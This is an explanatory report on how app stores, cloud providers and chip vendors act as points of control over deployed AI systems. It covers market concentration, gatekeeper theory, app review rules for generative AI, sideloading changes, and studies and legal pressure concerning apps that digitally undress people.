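# App Stores, Clouds and Chip Vendors as Points of Control over Deployed AI

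## How an AI system reaches its users and who can interrupt it

Most people who use an AI system reach it through companies that did not build it. A chatbot's developer trains the model, but an app store distributes the app, a cloud provider usually owns the computers that run the model, and a chip vendor supplies the processors in those computers. These companies are intermediaries between the developer and the users, and governments have tried to use that position to control AI systems after release, sometimes to stop serious harm and sometimes to suppress lawful speech.

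An intermediary, or a small group of them, becomes a chokepoint when much of the traffic has to pass through it and it can refuse to carry that traffic. The simplest use of a chokepoint is a takedown, in which a company removes an app, account or service. The company may decide to do this on its own or because a government demands it. The effect of a takedown depends largely on where it occurs between the developer and the user.

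### From the phone to the chip and back

Suppose someone in Madrid opens a chatbot app and asks for help with a tenancy agreement. The first intermediary was the store from which they installed the app. On an iPhone this was Apple's App Store, and on most Android phones outside China it was Google Play. Android users in China rely on stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, Tencent and others. A store can reject an app, refuse an update, or remove the app from one country's version of the store (a storefront) while leaving it available elsewhere. However, the app sends the user's question over the internet directly to the developer's servers, without going through the store, so a copy already on the phone will normally keep working after the store removes the app.

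When a message reaches the developer's service, software checks the user's account, may screen the message, adds standing instructions and passes the whole text to the model. OpenAI runs this service for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. The developer has finer control than any other company on the path because it can refuse a single account, country or kind of request.

Often the company whose name is on the app did not make the model, so two companies can refuse the request at this step. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of who takes part in AI supply chains, treats such user-facing firms as a separate group that depends on model providers and infrastructure. The chain can also include more layers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gathered relationships between AI organisations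 from more than 13,000 public documents. In one of them, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft both provides the infrastructure and distributes the models, and could refuse in either role.

The model runs in a data centre. The largest companies renting out this computing are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, followed by Oracle and by neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing from such providers, with OpenAI relying mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. A cloud provider can decline a customer, limit how much computing the customer rents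 or suspend its account. Governments may also want the provider to keep records on customers and verify what they run. Suspending an account takes the chatbot away from everyone whose requests that account served, including the tenant in Madrid.

Inside the data centre, specialised chips do the arithmetic that produces the answer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. A chip vendor normally takes no part in the computation once it has sold the chip, but it can refuse the next order or withhold software and support for chips it has already sold. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes how the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of these chips and how the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography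 machines that the most advanced ones require. Refusals this far up the chain take effect over months or years, while the answer to the tenancy question gets back to Madrid in seconds.

One company can occupy several of these positions. Google runs an app store, develops the Gemini models, rents out data centres and designs its own chip, the TPU. A Gemini request from an Android phone may therefore pass through no outside company except the network operators, and anyone who wants to interrupt it has to persuade or compel Google.

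### Training, inference and open weights

Training produces a model. Software passes enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changes them a little at a time so that the network's predictions improve. For a leading model, this takes a great many chips working together. xAI's Colossus system already ran on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in December 2024, according to a report that Cen and colleagues cite. The result of training is a large file of numbers, and inference means using that file to answer requests. A single answer needs very little computing compared with training, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the system.

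A cloud provider or chip vendor that wants to prevent a model from existing has to refuse to supply the developer before the training run is over, and it has relatively few large sites to watch. A company can restrict deployment at any time after release, limit the restriction to one country or one app, and reverse it later. But it has to maintain the restriction every day, across many more and smaller sites.

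In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of where six very large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, offered graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. They sorted countries into a "Compute North", whose chips suited training, a "Compute South", whose chips were more relevant to inference, and "Compute Deserts" with no public cloud AI chips at all. Thirty countries hosted some GPUs. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and in 13 of the 30 the best chip available was the V100, a model from 2017. The census counted cloud regions, not chips, and left out Google's TPUs, and three years of building have surely changed the distribution. If the pattern holds, more governments have inference hardware inside their borders than have hardware fit for training a leading model, so more of them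 can give orders to a data centre that runs a chatbot than to one that trains it. A developer that loses its computing in one country also has more alternatives for inference than for training.

The same amount of inference also requires fewer chips over time. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task over many steps, grew 4.6-fold while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Limiting the number of chips would therefore restrain deployed AI less than one would expect from the chip count.

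Everything so far assumes that the developer keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, but some developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer, who then has no account to suspend. Hopkins and colleagues give the research groups EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as examples of providers that release complete models. A cloud provider may still be able to interrupt use if the model is too big for ordinary machines, but a small model can run on a laptop or phone without a data centre. A website that hosts the weights can delete its own copy but nobody else's. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which one company's choice applies to all later use, which is why some people who worry about dangerous capabilities focus more on training and release than on what intermediaries can do afterwards.

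### How concentrated each layer is

Apple and Google supply the operating systems of nearly all smartphones outside China. In most countries, Apple's store is the only ordinary way to put an app on an iPhone, so nearly all iPhone app installations there go through it. Google has less control over installations because Android permits rival stores and sideloading, the installation of an app from outside the device maker's official store. Neither company controls what a user opens in a web browser.

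For cloud computing there are good quarterly figures. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports estimates by the analysts Synergy Research Group of each company's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure:

| Provider | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4% | 4% |

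The three leaders now hold 61% of the cloud market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put them at 63% a year earlier, after two years of slow increase, so their rise has at least paused. Much of the new competition comes from the AI industry. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, entered the list with 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave each had 2%. Anthropic now sells in this market while also being one of its biggest customers. Quarterly spending grew by 55% over the year, to $168 billion.

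Those figures cover every cloud service, including storage. Ownership of AI chips is a closer measure of who could switch off a model, and it is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone holds about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

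These shares go out of date quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) finds that Broadcom, which supplies the TPU, shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the total TPU stock that Epoch AI had credited to Google in April.

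Cen and colleagues measure concentration differently, by counting documented ties between companies. They use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all shares, which runs from near 0 (many equal firms) to 1 (a monopoly). Chips and computing are the most concentrated part of their network, with an index of 0.054. That is the same as a market of about 18 equal firms, although this part of the network includes 740 companies. Counting ties probably understates concentration, as they note, because a contract worth billions counts the same as a pilot project. The cloud revenue shares above give an index of roughly 0.135, equivalent to seven to eight equal firms.

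It is less clear whether concentration is growing. The paper concludes that it is, and two of its measures have drifted upwards. But the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same level of concentration has also risen, which suggests that concentration is falling. The data are also skewed towards large model developers, because the search started from 36 of them, and towards sources in English.

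Even seven or eight equal firms can be a chokepoint if a single government can give orders to all of them. Otherwise, a customer turned away by one could try the next. The eight American companies with at least 2% of the cloud market together hold about 74% of it. Apple, Google and Nvidia are also American.

### Gatekeepers, points of control and weaponized interdependence

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from but could have prevented. The standard case is an accountant or lawyer whose client commits fraud. One form of this liability, which Kraakman called gatekeeper liability, penalises private parties who could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The definition fits app stores and cloud providers fairly well, because they supply something the wrongdoer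 needs and can stop supplying it. It fits a chip vendor badly once the chip is sold, because there may be no cooperation left to withhold. Kraakman also treated gatekeeping as an enforcement device like any other, with its own problems of practicality and cost, so a company's ability to intervene does not settle whether the law should require it to.

Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, added the idea of a path that internet data follows from its source, through the source's internet provider, across the middle of the network, and through the recipient's provider to the recipient. Zittrain argued that the stage at which someone attempts control is among the most important influences on how well it works, both technically and as policy. The source is the natural target because it usually bears the clearest legal responsibility. But sources can be numerous, or can be private individuals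 who ignore the rules unless someone threatens them individually.

Zittrain's main example was a Pennsylvania law that let the state's attorney general obtain court orders requiring internet providers to block Pennsylvanians' access to illegal pornography, wherever it came from. He thought the law was clumsy and constitutionally vulnerable, but expected a refined version of the approach to succeed. Officials turn to app stores today for the same reason. A government that cannot compel a chatbot's foreign developer to act may well be able to compel the company that distributes the app domestically.

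Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, moved the question from courts to relations between states. They argued that large networks tend to grow a few heavily connected hubs, and that a state with legal authority over those hubs can coerce others through them. Earlier liberal scholars had expected global networks to have several rival hubs and to make countries depend on one another more or less mutually, with imbalances that shrink over time. Farrell and Newman distinguished the panopticon effect, which is the power to obtain information from a hub about everyone who uses it, from the chokepoint effect, which is the power to cut an adversary off.

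To make hub companies hand over information or exclude other countries, a state needs suitable domestic laws and institutions as well as jurisdiction over the companies. It can have one of these powers without the other. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies had both in international financial messaging. On the internet, the United States could make hub companies hand over information but lacked the institutions to demand that they exclude other countries.

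A company may be able to interrupt an AI system without seeing users' conversations with it. In the case of the tenancy question, Apple can withdraw the app from Spain without seeing any of the conversation, although the developer does see it. A chip vendor ordinarily sees neither the user nor the text, but its refusal to sell chips could eventually leave a developer unable to answer any users.

### A rough test of reach

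A simple product helps in judging claims about what a takedown will accomplish. It is an illustration, not an estimate drawn from data:

share of use stopped = share passing through the intermediary × share of targets found and removed × (1 − share of users who switch route)

Suppose 60% of the use of some kind of harmful app goes through one app store. If the store removes 80% of the offending apps and half of the affected users move to a website or another store, about a quarter of the total use stops (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24). Even with perfect detection and no switching, the store could stop at most 60% of the use, because the rest doesn't go through it.

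The formula treats every app as equally popular. The store will stop more use than the formula implies if it finds the popular apps first, which seems likely, and less if removed apps return under new names. The third factor, substitution, is the hardest to know in advance and may grow as users learn other routes. The first factor varies widely between systems. A cloud provider may carry all the use of a chatbot that runs only in its data centres, but none of the use of an open-weight model on someone's laptop.

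The product does not include lawful use. Zittrain recounts how the US Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress had aimed at material reaching children, because they would in effect have restricted what adults could see. A takedown that stops a quarter of an app's harmful use may also stop a good deal of harmless use, which needs to be counted separately.

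## How app stores admit, remove and disable AI apps

An app store has the most control over an AI app before anyone has installed it, when the developer still needs the store's approval. Once people have installed the app, the store can remove it from its listings or block its updates, but most sanctions leave existing copies running.

### From registration to listing

A developer starts by opening an account with Apple or Google and proving its identity. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the information developers provide must be truthful and current, and apps in highly regulated fields, such as healthcare and banking, should come from the organisation that provides the service. The store can also close a developer's account. Apple closed more than 193,000 for fraud and abuse in 2025, according to the series of developer notices headed by its *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.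 Closures on that scale suggest that offenders can open accounts fairly easily, and perhaps return with new ones.

The developer then submits the finished app with a description, screenshots and notes for the reviewer. Apple scans the app for malware and a human reviewer tries it out, so the developer has to supply a working login or demonstration mode and keep the app's servers running. Apple reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours, according to its guide, *App Review*. More than 40% of unresolved problems concern completeness (crashes, placeholder text, missing information), so much of the work is ordinary quality control. Google Play also combines automated checks with human review.

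The age rating depends on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire. Since 16 November 2026, Apple has asked whether an app includes a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content. If the developer answers yes, the app gets a minimum rating of 18+. Developers must answer the question for every app by 12 January 2027. Parental controls use the rating, and in some places, such as Texas, the law also requires the store to check account holders' ages.

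After approval, the developer chooses which of Apple's 175 storefronts will carry the app, and it can take up to a day to appear in all of them. Its visibility then depends heavily on search results, charts and advertisements. Apple forbids developers to manipulate these and may change inappropriate keywords, but its guidelines do not explain how it calculates the rankings. Apple's promotion of apps can also undercut its review of them. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes an investigation in which the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Apple's search suggestions and advertisements directed users to undressing apps.

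### Rules for generative AI

Neither store bans generative AI, and both hold the app's developer responsible for what the model produces. Apple's guidelines classify chatbots as software that an app may offer even though it is not part of the app's own files. Developers are "responsible for all such software offered in" their apps. A chatbot app needs a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it and the ability to block abusive users. It must also keep under-age users away from anything that exceeds the app's age rating.

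Google Play announced its first separate policy for generative AI in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). The current policy covers apps built around a chatbot and apps that generate images or video from prompts. It requires "prohibiting and preventing the generation of Restricted Content", which includes material that exploits children or helps people deceive others. Users must be able to report offensive output "without needing to exit the app", and developers should use those reports to improve their filters. In a separate explanation, Google says developers are responsible for ensuring that their apps do not generate offensive content.

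A developer that rents its model can filter the output or change the instructions it sends with each request, but it normally can't retrain the model. The store's sanction therefore falls on the developer, and affects the model's maker only if the developer complains or switches to another supplier.

Apple has separate rules for user-generated content, including content that people make with AI tools and share. In October 2026 it extended these rules to "nonconsensual intimate imagery — including imagery generated using AI tools", which apps must now actively prevent and remove. Apple already banned pornographic apps, so the change mainly affects general-purpose apps that people can misuse.

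Since November 2025, Apple has also required apps to disclose when personal data will be "shared with third parties, including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Apple enforces this in app review. *iOS App Review*, a developer's post on Apple's developer forum, describes repeated rejections of an app with an optional AI feature. The reviewer objected that the app did not clearly explain what data it sent, name the recipient and ask permission. *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide by the software-testing company QAwerk, reports that Google added a matching requirement in July 2026. Under these rules, users learn which AI company gets their data, but a reviewer looking at a consent screen can't check what that company does with it.

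### Complaints, removal and appeal

Anyone can report an app to Apple as unsafe or in breach of the guidelines. In June 2026, Apple added a sequence of steps for user-generated content, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in company policies. Apple first asks the developer to take down the offending content and provide a plan for improving compliance. Depending on the response, it may remove the app until the developer demonstrates improvement. Egregious or repeated violations can lead to immediate removal from the store and the developer programme.

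Apple had already used a similar approach with Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users complained that people were making sexualised deepfakes with it. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Apple warned xAI that it would remove the app, and approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards. Such a threat should work best on a large developer with many iPhone users, because the developer of a cheap clone loses little when Apple removes it and may have several more ready.

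A developer who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to Apple's App Review Board, once per rejected submission. After Apple terminates an account, the developer may submit a written plan for improvement, and Apple may restore the account once it has confirmed the changes. Apple itself decides both appeals and reinstatements. Its guidelines provide no appeal for users who lose access to an app.

Apple's guidelines give it wide discretion. Apple says it will reject content that is "over the line" and cites a Supreme Court justice's remark about knowing it when one sees it. This lets Apple act against a new kind of harmful AI app before anyone has written a rule about it. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Apple removed an app such as ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of US immigration agents, because of its rules or because of political pressure.

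### What each sanction does to installed copies

Apple's guidelines describe removal and termination at length but do not cover copies already installed. The effects below follow from how the two systems work and from past cases.

| Sanction | Effect on new users | Effect on installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Search suppression | They can install the app but are less likely to find it | None |
| Removal from one storefront | They can't install it through that country's store | They keep working, normally without updates |
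| Global removal | They can't install it from the store anywhere | They keep working without updates |
| Blocked update | They get the last approved version | They stay on the last approved version |
| Termination of the developer account | They can't install any of the developer's apps from the store | They keep working, but none of the developer's apps gets updates |
| Revocation of a signing certificate | They can't install apps that rely on the certificate | Store copies keep working; a company's in-house iPhone apps stop opening |
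| Remote disabling | Usually accompanies removal | They stop working or disappear |

Google Play can formally sanction an app by limiting its visibility while leaving it available through a direct link. This can cut off casual users without much publicity. But it does little to stop people who are looking for that particular app, and they may account for much of the harmful use.

Removing an app from a store does more damage over time than on the first day. When a US law led Apple to withdraw TikTok in January 2025, Apple told users that existing copies would stay on their phones, but that they could not reinstall the app if they deleted it or move it to a new phone. As phones wear out and operating systems change, the old copies become less useful.

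When an app store blocks an update, users may be left with the version that has the problem. Apple partly addresses this by not delaying bug fixes for apps already in its store over guideline breaches, unless the breach raises legal or safety issues. Developers of AI apps often don't need an update, because they can fix the model's behaviour on the server.

Before an iPhone runs an app, it checks a cryptographic signature that shows who vouches for the software. Apple signs the copies distributed through its own store, so revoking a developer's signing certificate does not affect them. Apps that a company distributes to its own staff rely on the company's certificate. Apple revoked Facebook's in January 2019, after Facebook had used it to distribute a data-collecting app to the public, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped opening. A certificate's expiry is usually less disruptive than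 its revocation. An older Apple certificate authority for Mac software expires on 1 February 2027. Installer packages signed under it will no longer install after that date, but Apple expects properly signed and timestamped Mac apps to keep working.

Only remote disabling targets the copy of an app already on a phone. Google's Play Protect scans apps on Android phones, including those from outside Google Play, and can disable or delete any it classes as harmful. In 2011, Google used an earlier version of this power to delete malware from users' phones. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed in 2008 that Apple could remotely remove malicious apps from iPhones. There seems to be no public case of either company doing this to a mainstream chatbot.

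### Why review fits AI apps badly

App review developed for software whose behaviour is mostly contained in the file the developer submits. With a typical chatbot, the reviewer installs that file and types some prompts, but the answers come from the developer's server. The developer can later switch to another model, rewrite the model's standing instructions or turn off a filter without changing the app on the phone, so the store has nothing new to review.

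Apple's rules against changing an app after approval only partly cover a change to the model behind it. One forbids apps to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". A chatbot's answers are text or images, so changing its model need not involve downloading code. In October 2026 Apple created a separate guideline for its ban on hidden features, which covers developers who misrepresent an app during review and then add functions that were not in the submitted version. An image editor that adds a function for digitally undressing people the week after approval clearly breaks this rule, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot breaks it by switching to a newer model that happens to refuse fewer requests.

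Even an unchanged model is hard to test by hand. Suppose a chatbot produces forbidden material for one in every 1,000 typical prompts, and a reviewer tries 50. The reviewer has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of seeing a violation, and would need roughly 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance. An app that handles a million such prompts a day would produce about 1,000 violations in that time. Reviewers can find violations more often by deliberately trying to provoke them, but users who want forbidden material can do the same.

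Apple also describes coordinated operations by developers who hide harmful content from reviewers until their apps are approved. It reports that it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers in 2025. That figure is weak evidence of how well review works without an estimate of how many such apps got through.

App review is better at checking the parts of an app that don't change after approval. A reviewer can see whether the app has a button for reporting output, whether it asks before sending data to an AI company, and whether its age rating fits its advertised purpose. An app that includes a small model in its own files is also easier to control, because replacing the model normally requires an update, though reviewers still can't test every prompt. For models that run on servers, the stores depend mostly on complaints and outside investigations after release.

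### Other stores, sideloading and the web

An app store's sanctions matter less when people can get the app somewhere else. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, made Apple allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Qualifying developers can also distribute apps to users there from their own websites. Apple charges a 5% commission on digital transactions in apps distributed outside its store in the EU. It later allowed other app stores in Japan, starting with iOS 26.2, and in Brazil, starting with iOS 26.5.

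Apple still checks these apps through a process called notarisation, which applies only some of the guidelines. In the February 2026 text, the rules on hidden features, data sent to third-party AI and age limits for chatbots applied to notarised apps, but the bans on pornography and the requirement that chatbots have a content filter did not. So an AI app that Apple had refused for sexual content could have qualified for another store. Apple can also block an app from alternative distribution, and in October 2026 it made clear that it would block apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation. The EU's rules have therefore reduced Apple's power over content much more than its technical ability to stop an app.

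Google, by contrast, is tightening its control over sideloading. Android has always allowed it, so a developer expelled from Google Play could offer the same app on a website without telling Google who they were. Google began to change this on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026), apps from participating stores now install on certified Android devices there only if Google has verified the developer's identity. Users can still sideload unregistered apps through a deliberately slower process that Google calls an advanced flow.

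Android's developer verification rules take effect worldwide starting in January 2027. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that installing an unverified app will take several steps and a 24-hour wait. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the system covers all sources of apps but gives experienced users a way around it.

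The advanced flow is a kind of opt-out, so Keep Android Open, a campaign against the change, goes too far when it argues that Google will block every app whose developer has not registered, paid and handed over government identification, with "no opt-out". But the objection to central registration has some force. Volunteers and developers who need to stay anonymous may be unwilling to give Google their identity, and many ordinary users will give up when they meet a day's wait. Verification also gives Google a record of who is behind apps that never passed through its store. That record would help against a developer who keeps bringing back the same undressing app, but it would also help a government find the author of an app it dislikes. Verification does not establish whether an app's AI is safe, and an identified developer can still change the model after release.

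Web apps avoid these controls, so a chatbot that runs in a browser needs no approval from an app store, and its developer can change it at any time. Apple recommends the web to developers who dislike its rules, and users can put a website's icon on the home screen. The developer loses the store's search traffic, its payment system and some access to the phone's functions. This is a serious loss for an app that needs the camera or works in the background, but it matters less for a chatbot, which mostly needs a text box.

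### Stores that distribute their own AI

Apple and Google review AI apps that compete with their own products and those of their partners. Google distributes Gemini. Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone under an agreement with OpenAI, and planned for its new version of Siri to rely partly on Google's Gemini technology, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. Either company can favour one chatbot without removing the others, by ranking it higher in the store's search results or building it into the operating system, where rivals can't put theirs.

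xAI and its sister company X Corp made this accusation in August 2025, when they sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that the two had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and generative AI chatbots, as Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) summarises the case. One part of the complaint concerned the agreement to integrate ChatGPT into the iPhone. Another, which AppleInsider's *Elon Musk's X corp files to dismiss App Store favoritism case* (2026) describes, was that Apple gave OpenAI preferential treatment over xAI's apps in the App Store.

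No court has decided whether that was true. In September 2026, X Corp and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI. The companies disclosed no terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the rest of the case (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The judge ordered SpaceXAI and Apple to give him a copy for private review (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then refused to let OpenAI see it, AppleInsider reported on 18 September (*OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026). The claims against OpenAI were still pending then.

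Public evidence on whether Apple favours ChatGPT over rival apps is mixed. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps in January 2025, after ChatGPT had become part of the iPhone, so Apple was not keeping every rival out of first place. The chart position doesn't show whether Apple favoured ChatGPT in search or in its editors' recommendations, and outsiders can't check without knowing how Apple ranks apps. Apple's relationship with OpenAI has also changed. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*), so it now reviews updates to ChatGPT while suing the company that makes it.

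Siri may become a second place, after the App Store, where Apple can admit or exclude apps. With the iOS 27.3 beta, any developer can connect an app to Siri AI, which can then carry out users' requests through the app. Apple has not yet published the full terms and usage policies. If people come to use apps mainly through Siri, an app in the store that Siri never chooses will be in much the same position as one at the bottom of the search results. The EU's competition rules for large platforms can cover virtual assistants, but Constantin reports that the EU had not designated any as of mid-September 2026. Siri AI is not available on iPhones in the EU, and Apple says it is working with the EU to find a way forward.

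## App stores and apps that undress people in photographs

Undressing apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a nude image. They are the fullest test so far of whether app stores can limit harm from AI, because Apple and Google both ban them, hardly anyone defends them, and outsiders checked both stores repeatedly during 2026. If the stores can't keep these apps out, they will probably do worse with AI harms that are harder to recognise.

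### What a watchdog group found in three searches

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's App Store and Google Play for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of apps from the top results, and dozens more from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. The testers used only AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They asked image and video generators to undress the woman in the picture, and asked face-swapping apps to put her face on a nude body. They did not pay for anything, so they counted some apps based on the templates advertised on their home screens. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store, including 38 that were in both, for a total of 64 different apps.

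The follow-up in April examined whether the stores were helping people find these apps. Using new accounts, the testers entered seven search terms in each store and tried the first ten apps that came up for each. About 40% of the apps they tried in each store could undress a woman or show her in very little clothing. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, an advertisement for such an app topped the results in three Apple searches, and two Google searches showed a scrolling row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more undressing apps and Google's to two. Apple sells and places the advertisements in its store, so it was taking money to promote apps that its rules prohibit.

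A third study, in October, used four accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls on. By then both stores had blocked searches for the most explicit terms, which suggests that the April findings had some effect. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that the accounts still reached 135 undressing apps through more ordinary searches. Parental controls did little because developers had rated many of the apps as suitable for children. A Taiwanese news report on the study, 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守* (2026), mentions a face-swapping app rated for ages four and up whose advertising icon showed a woman performing oral sex.

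| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing apps found | 47 on Apple's store, 55 on Google Play | 18 on Apple's store, 20 on Google Play | 135 across both |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Apps Apple removed | 28 | 15 | 25 |
| Apps Google removed | 31 | 7 | 6 |

These counts don't show a trend, because the group searched for different terms and went further down the results in October. The download figures are also a poor guide to how many people made nude images, because they cover everyone who ever installed the apps, for any purpose. The October apps average about 40 million downloads each, so the list must include some very popular general-purpose editors. The definition is also broad. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google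 Stores* (2026) reports that the October tally includes apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie.

The January removals are more informative because the stores had a list of the apps. They removed a little under 60% of the listings. Apple warned some of the other developers that it would remove their apps unless they fixed them, and a few did. Bizo Mobile, a Polish developer whose clothes-fitting app had produced a topless image, released an Android update with stronger filters within days and said the iPhone version would take longer.

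### Face-swapping apps and the problem with banning a category

Most of the apps in these studies do not present themselves as undressing apps. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, a working paper from Cornell and Georgetown universities (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026), examines how many apps that look harmless can undress people. The researchers collected 420 apps by searching both stores for "face swap". They excluded those that did not work or did not let users supply both the face and the body pictures, which left 155. They paid for access where necessary and gave each app four pairs of AI-generated images, each with a clothed person's face and a nude body. The pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin.

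Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) completed all four swaps, 30 blocked all four, and 16 blocked only some. In half of those 16, the filter failed only on people with dark skin. Reface, the most popular app in the sample, with over 100 million Android installs, was one of the 16.

The researchers then looked for anything in an app's listing that indicated it could make nude images. None of the 155 descriptions mentioned undressing anyone. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, and apps whose terms of service prohibited abuse were no more likely to have a working filter. Reviewers therefore have to test an app to find out whether it can make nude images, because they will learn almost nothing about this from its listing and legal documents.

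Google's policy bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", so a developer can comply with its wording by not making the claim. Any ban that defines the forbidden apps by their advertising has this problem. But a ban on the underlying capability would remove far too many legitimate apps. People also use face-swapping to make harmless jokes with their friends, and inpainting, which replaces part of a picture with generated content, is a standard tool in photo editors, including Photoshop. Most general-purpose AI models that can edit pictures from a written prompt have a similar capability.

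Daffalla and colleagues instead recommend that stores refuse any app that generates or alters images of people unless the app blocks nudity. The usual objection is that adults may lawfully make explicit images of themselves or of people who consent. This objection is weaker for these two stores, which already exclude pornography, but it would be serious if a government imposed the same rule on all software. Filters also make mistakes, so the rule would block some harmless editing.

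Some evidence suggests that such a rule helps. When the researchers ran their tests, Google Play required generative AI apps to prevent prohibited content, and the researchers found no equivalent rule in Apple's guidelines. In the tests, 59% of the Google Play apps and 80% of the apps from Apple's store completed every nude swap. The difference is statistically significant, but the two samples contained different apps, and the same search term may have brought up different kinds of app in each store. Even if Google's rule explains the whole difference, most of the Android apps tested still broke that rule.

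A safeguards rule also needs to define what the app must refuse. Kindroid, a companion app, would not produce a topless picture for the Tech Transparency Project but did produce a bikini picture, which the group considered a breach of Google's rule against degrading people. Kindroid replied that its filter had worked as designed and that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for Reface said that Google had investigated the app after the January study and found it fully compliant. Making a bikini picture of a classmate without her consent can be abusive, but a filter that processes only the picture and the request can't detect whether she agreed. The face-swap study avoided this problem by testing only nude bodies, so its figure of 109 apps is easier to interpret than the watchdog group's totals.

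### San Francisco's letters

By the summer, prosecutors as well as researchers were putting pressure on the stores. In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. In July, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google Play. Chiu had earlier sued the operators of undressing websites.

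The letters accused the stores of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography, TechSpot reported, because they hosted the apps, processed the payments made in them and kept a share. The city relied on California laws against supporting deepfake services, according to the ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues*. This theory concerns what the stores themselves do for the developer. A store can argue that it is not responsible for what a developer's app produces, but it is harder to deny responsibility for payments that the store itself processes. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) also distinguishes payment systems from content moderation.

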